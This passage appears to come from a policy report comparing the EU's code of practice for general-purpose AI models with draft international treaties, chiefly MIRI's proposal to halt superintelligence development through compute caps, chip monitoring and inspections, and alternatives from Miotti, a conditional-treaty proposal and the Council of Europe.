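2. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024 and commented on successive drafts.
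3. The chairs delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.
4. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate.
5. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply the next day. A developer that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. One that does not sign must show that it complies by some other adequate means.
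6. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code is voluntary. The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code, but it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Signing does not give a company immunity. It mainly spares the company from having to persuade regulators that its own method is good enough, which could be expensive and uncertain.

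### How the safety chapter changed between drafts

The chairs published three drafts before the final text. The first, in November 2024, was an outline with many open questions. It listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second, in December, added detailed measures and indicators for judging whether a company had carried them out.

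The third draft, in March 2025, dropped most of the indicators and organised the safety chapter into 16 commitments. It also cut the list of risks that every developer had to assess down to four. Developers only had to consider the others, which included discrimination and automated research. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the chairs were making protection of fundamental rights optional.

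The chairs had some legal basis for the narrower list. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. The final text, with ten safety commitments, was a partial compromise. It kept the four compulsory risks, but developers must also follow a process for identifying others, including risks to fundamental rights.

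Outside evaluation caused a similar dispute. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require it. The final code generally requires it for models with systemic risk, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception deals with the shortage of auditors that worried American legislators, but it also gives developers little reason to search hard for an evaluator.

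Companies had ample opportunity to argue for such changes. Model developers attended their own workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave the industry better access. The shorter final text suits developers, but a code that smaller companies could not follow would have had little practical value.

### Who signed, and what enforcement has changed

Twenty-six companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The code's provisions on outside evaluation partly support that complaint. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

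A company that refuses to sign the code, whether Meta or a Chinese developer, must still comply with the Act if it offers its models in the EU. During the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules, and the AI Office said it would assume signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That year has ended, and the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

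Four months is too soon to expect a fine, because the Commission must first give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. But the possible penalties are far larger than in the United States. A developer with €10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards, normally before it puts the model on the market, so officials can question a developer's reasoning without waiting for an incident.

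### Why the European experts had more effect

| | Brazil | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official invitation | The Senate's president appointed the jurists | None known | The Act called for a code; the AI Office appointed the chairs |
| Control of the final text | Both houses of Congress | The government and national legislature | The chairs wrote it; the Commission and AI Board judged it |
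| Speed | Experts took just under ten months; no law after four more years | First draft two months after the state announced its plan; not enacted | Experts took just over nine months; legal effect within four weeks |
| Effect on developers | None yet | None directly | Accepted way to comply with duties backed by fines |

The Brazilian and European experts worked at nearly the same speed, so slow drafting does not explain the difference. Brazil's jurists wrote the whole law, including who would enforce it and whose rights it would protect, and elected politicians then reopened those decisions. The European chairs started after legislators had settled such questions. Their text did not need a parliamentary vote, which made it faster to adopt, but elected members who disliked a draft could do little more than protest.

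Europe's advantage in speed also shrinks if the count starts in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The EU then took more than four years to finish the code. The political bargaining took as long as it has in Brazil so far, but most of it came before the experts began. Leaving the technical details to a code should save more time on revisions, since the chairs' successors can rewrite them without reopening the Act.

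An official invitation helped the Brazilian jurists get their text introduced within six months, and the Senate kept most of its structure. The invitation gave them no control over later changes or the timetable, however. The Chinese scholars had no such route into the legislature. The European chairs had more influence because a binding law already called for their code, and companies that disliked it knew the Commission might write the rules instead.

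Brazil could eventually use a similar method. The Senate's version of its bill provides for self-regulation and certification, and leaves much of the detail on risk assessments to regulators. If Congress passes the bill, the ANPD could ask experts to write a code on frontier models, which the jurists had little reason to consider in 2022.

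## Draft treaties on advanced AI

No law now in force caps how powerful a model a developer may train, but several researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for more than twenty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Two months earlier, MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website carries another version of the treaty, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty,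 with Annotations*.

### Why the authors wrote a full text

According to MIRI, members of both houses of the US Congress had asked which specific proposals would help. The institute chose to write the text that it thought would solve the problem, for a time when world leaders take the danger seriously, rather than a modest bill that might pass soon. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist today, but they want governments to have something ready to negotiate from when it does. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, adds that many policies lack support until a crisis or a wave of public feeling supplies it. The emergency health powers act of 2001 gives this argument some support, since its drafters had started years before and so could move within weeks.

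The authors admit in the book version that they are "not well-versed in international law". They call their numbers guesses and expect governments and specialists to redraft the text. To make up for their inexperience, they borrowed heavily from existing treaties. The preamble and first article follow the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the short-notice inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a note after each article lists its precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that a precedent shows states have accepted such a clause before, but doesn't show that it will work for AI. No article in the November text sets out how states ratify the agreement or when it comes into force, although several deadlines run from that date.

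### The ban and the training limits

Article I forbids members from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, or from letting anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that safely, so in practice the ban depends mostly on the numerical limits in Articles II and IV.

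| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Report, advance approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |
| Over 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the usual American threshold, and exceeding it would breach the treaty rather than just trigger paperwork. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Members could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily. The treaty's technical staff could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The drafters would have preferred to limit models' abilities directly, but they settled for limiting computation, as American legislators did.

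### Control of chips

Articles V to VII deal with hardware, which is much easier to find than software. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

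Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Taiwan would be hard to admit as a member because its status is disputed, but under the proposal it could accept inspections by separate agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

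The declared facilities would have cameras, power meters and resident inspectors to check that nobody was training a prohibited model. Operators might have to connect their chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Limits on research and ways to catch cheating

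Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. A research division would classify each activity as banned or as controlled, meaning that officials monitor it. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

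Under Article IX, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. They cite American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research as a precedent, but note that courts have never settled whether those rules violate the right to free speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would probably face the same challenge in the United States.

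Article X relies largely on national intelligence services. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide activities from them, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year.

### Outsiders, the governing body and withdrawal

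Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. This would give them a reason to join, much as cheaper loans encouraged countries to join the aircraft finance treaty. Under Article XII, if credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would also have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had ended.

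An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Its staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would run inspections and propose new limits. In an emergency, the head of the staff could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council could also amend the treaty for all members, so a country such as France or India that joined would be accepting in advance whatever amendments the United States and China later agreed on.

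A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Other members could still take action against it after it left. Neither leading power seems likely to comply with this if it had decided to leave. MIRI acknowledges the difficulty and mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's data centres.

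The two versions of the text have the same numerical limits but distribute power very differently.

| | Book version | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, ten elected | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Approval of a monitored run | Automatic after 30 days unless the agency extends its review | Written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
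| Training methods in a monitored run | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless the run breaks the treaty | Staff share it with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Any member can block one | The council decides |

The November version is easier to negotiate because only two governments have to agree on it, but the book version gives other countries a better reason to regard the rules as their own.

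### One training run under the November text

Suppose a company in a member state wants to train a language model with 5 × 10^23 operations on 512 H100s. This would take about 11 days if the chips ran at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as in MIRI's examples.

1. The company has far more than 16 H100s, so they must already be in a declared and monitored facility.
2. The run falls between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, so it is legal only with approval. The company cannot lower its total by using less precise arithmetic, because the definition counts 8-bit operations in full.
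3. Before training starts, the company's government sends the technical staff an estimate of the computation and all the training code, and gives them supervised access to the data.
4. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only approved methods. Both must consent in writing, and Article IV sets no deadline for their answer.
5. During training, the staff can ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if its abilities or behaviour worry them.
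6. Afterwards they can test the finished model and use the results to argue for different limits.

If the company used the same 5 × 10^23 operations to improve a model that existed before the agreement, it would exceed the 10^23 limit and could not get ordinary approval. It could try to avoid detection by using only 16 chips, but the run would take a year.

If the company trained its model without approval, the treaty would presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence. A government that discovered the training run would have to stop it and report it. Other members could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for an inspection. The council could order the company's government to surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

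The procedure has a serious weakness when the company is American or Chinese, because an inspection needs the council's consensus and the company's own government could veto it. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, as the draft expects both countries to do anyway. Under the book version, a majority of the 15 members could send inspectors despite one government's objection.

### Two other proposals

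*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a much shorter treaty, published two years before MIRI's. A later review also credits Akash Wasil as an author. Like MIRI's treaty, it bans training AI systems with more than 10^24 operations, but it also bans possessing or using them. Above 10^21 operations, it requires safeguards such as outside audits. If it came into force today, people would have to stop using every model above the 10^24 limit, including some that have been free for anyone to download for years.

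Miotti left most of the treaty's institutions and procedures for later. Members would promise to negotiate in good faith over an international agency, report their own large stocks of chips, and meet every year in Geneva to review the cap. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The treaty would come into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry for it to restrict.

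*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed this and other proposals and found suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. It then proposed a conditional treaty, set out as a list of provisions rather than a full text. Development above a threshold could continue unless a government's AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, found the risk unacceptable. That government would then have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

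A conditional treaty requires less of governments because it does not stop progress in advance. Its weakness is the test that triggers a pause. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute saying that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. A dangerous model might pass, and the institutes might disagree. China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared. The proposal leaves the threshold to the institutes, which avoids setting a number that could become outdated but postpones the hardest negotiation.

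### The treaty that governments wrote themselves

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first binding international treaty on AI. A framework convention states general duties and leaves details for later. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China. They adopted it in May 2024, after about two years of formal talks.

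The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Members must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain and consider whether to ban particular uses. The rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each member may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures", a compromise with governments that wanted to leave the private sector out.

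The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model in its own laboratory and remain outside the convention until late in the process. The convention sets no computation threshold and provides for no inspections.

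The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the ten signatories on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to come into force. Official sponsorship and modest duties brought signatures quickly, but a year after opening, the convention had no ratifications.

| | MIRI, November 2025 | Miotti | Conditional treaty | Council of Europe |
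|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Fifteen articles with commentary | Fourteen articles | List of provisions | Adopted treaty |
| Rule for powerful models | Ban on training above 10^24 | Ban on training and use above 10^24 | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Risk assessment, with no computation limit |
| Military AI | No general exemption | Covered | Ideally covered | National defence exempt |
| Main check on members | Chip monitoring, inspections and spying | Self-reporting, with an agency to follow | Audits and chip tracking | Reports to a conference of members |

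### Better training methods and the compute limit

Better training methods would weaken the treaty's limits, as they weaken the thresholds in state law. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer today could match DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations, well below the limit meant to exclude it. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would also have to fall, to about five after one year and two after two years, to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

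Scher and colleagues reply that this is why the treaty must restrict research as well as computation, and why officials need the power to lower the limits quickly. Their reply is consistent, but restricting research makes the treaty much more intrusive. It also requires stopping small teams that might need only ordinary computers. The researchers concede that the agreement would fail if someone found a new approach to AI that used far less computation.

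The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement looks less safe now that AI models do a growing share of the leading developers' own research. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and that use would be harder to monitor.

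### Secrets exposed by inspection

A developer's training code is among its most valuable secrets, and a data centre may also hold military or medical data. Under the November text, American and Chinese inspectors would see the code for every monitored run, including runs by companies from other countries.

To limit leaks, the draft requires supervised and logged access, bans inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and provides for less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. Both the inspected country and the accuser would have to approve the team for a challenge inspection. The approved list of methods also helps, since a run that uses only known techniques should reveal fewer new ones. These protections would reduce casual leaks, but an expert who has read a rival's code would still remember it. The authors count the risk of leaks among the drawbacks of their plan and consider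 it smaller than the danger of an unchecked race.

### Force against outsiders

An attack on a foreign data centre could start a war, particularly if the country attacked had nuclear weapons. The attack might also be based on faulty intelligence, because training a banned model can look much like other large-scale computing from the outside.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, stating the rules openly makes deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. They also expect a coalition led by the two strongest AI powers to persuade most countries without force.

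This answer is legally weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not obviously an armed attack. Members could promise one another not to treat a strike as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country that never joined. The council reviews a strike only after it happens, and since the council works by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A safer text could require the council's approval beforehand, though this would slow the response.

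### Ending the halt

MIRI's agreement has no expiry date and sets no conditions for resuming training. The council would need consensus to lift the limits, so either power could keep them in place indefinitely. A government that expects great medical or economic benefits from AI may hesitate to sign on those terms.

The accompanying report suggests conditions for resuming AI development: a field of safety research with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate, and the treaty itself leaves them out. In the notes to the book version, MIRI explains that agreeing on how development should eventually continue would be "an extra difficult step", and that leaders can agree to stop the race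 without it. This omission may help to get a treaty signed, but it postpones the dispute to a time when the two powers may trust each other less. Miotti's draft does include a test, allowing the agency to lift the cap once it has "compelling evidence" that it can build such systems safely, but it does not define what would count as compelling. The conditional treaty largely avoids the problem because each pause concerns a particular model.

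### Whether any government has taken up the texts

As of December 2026, no government is known to have sponsored any of the three unofficial proposals, and none of the proposals has a negotiating mandate. The members of Congress who asked MIRI for ideas are not known to have introduced a resolution based on its draft. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes a possible path to adoption but names no state that has started on it.

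The United Nations has created forums where a treaty's sponsor could raise the subject. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue among governments. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and governments do not negotiate treaties in the dialogue. The following month Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exert centralised control over AI. China has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI but has not proposed a cap on AI training.

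MIRI's proposed path therefore starts with much smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Later they would open secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs and test ways to verify limits together. The two countries have one modest precedent, a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
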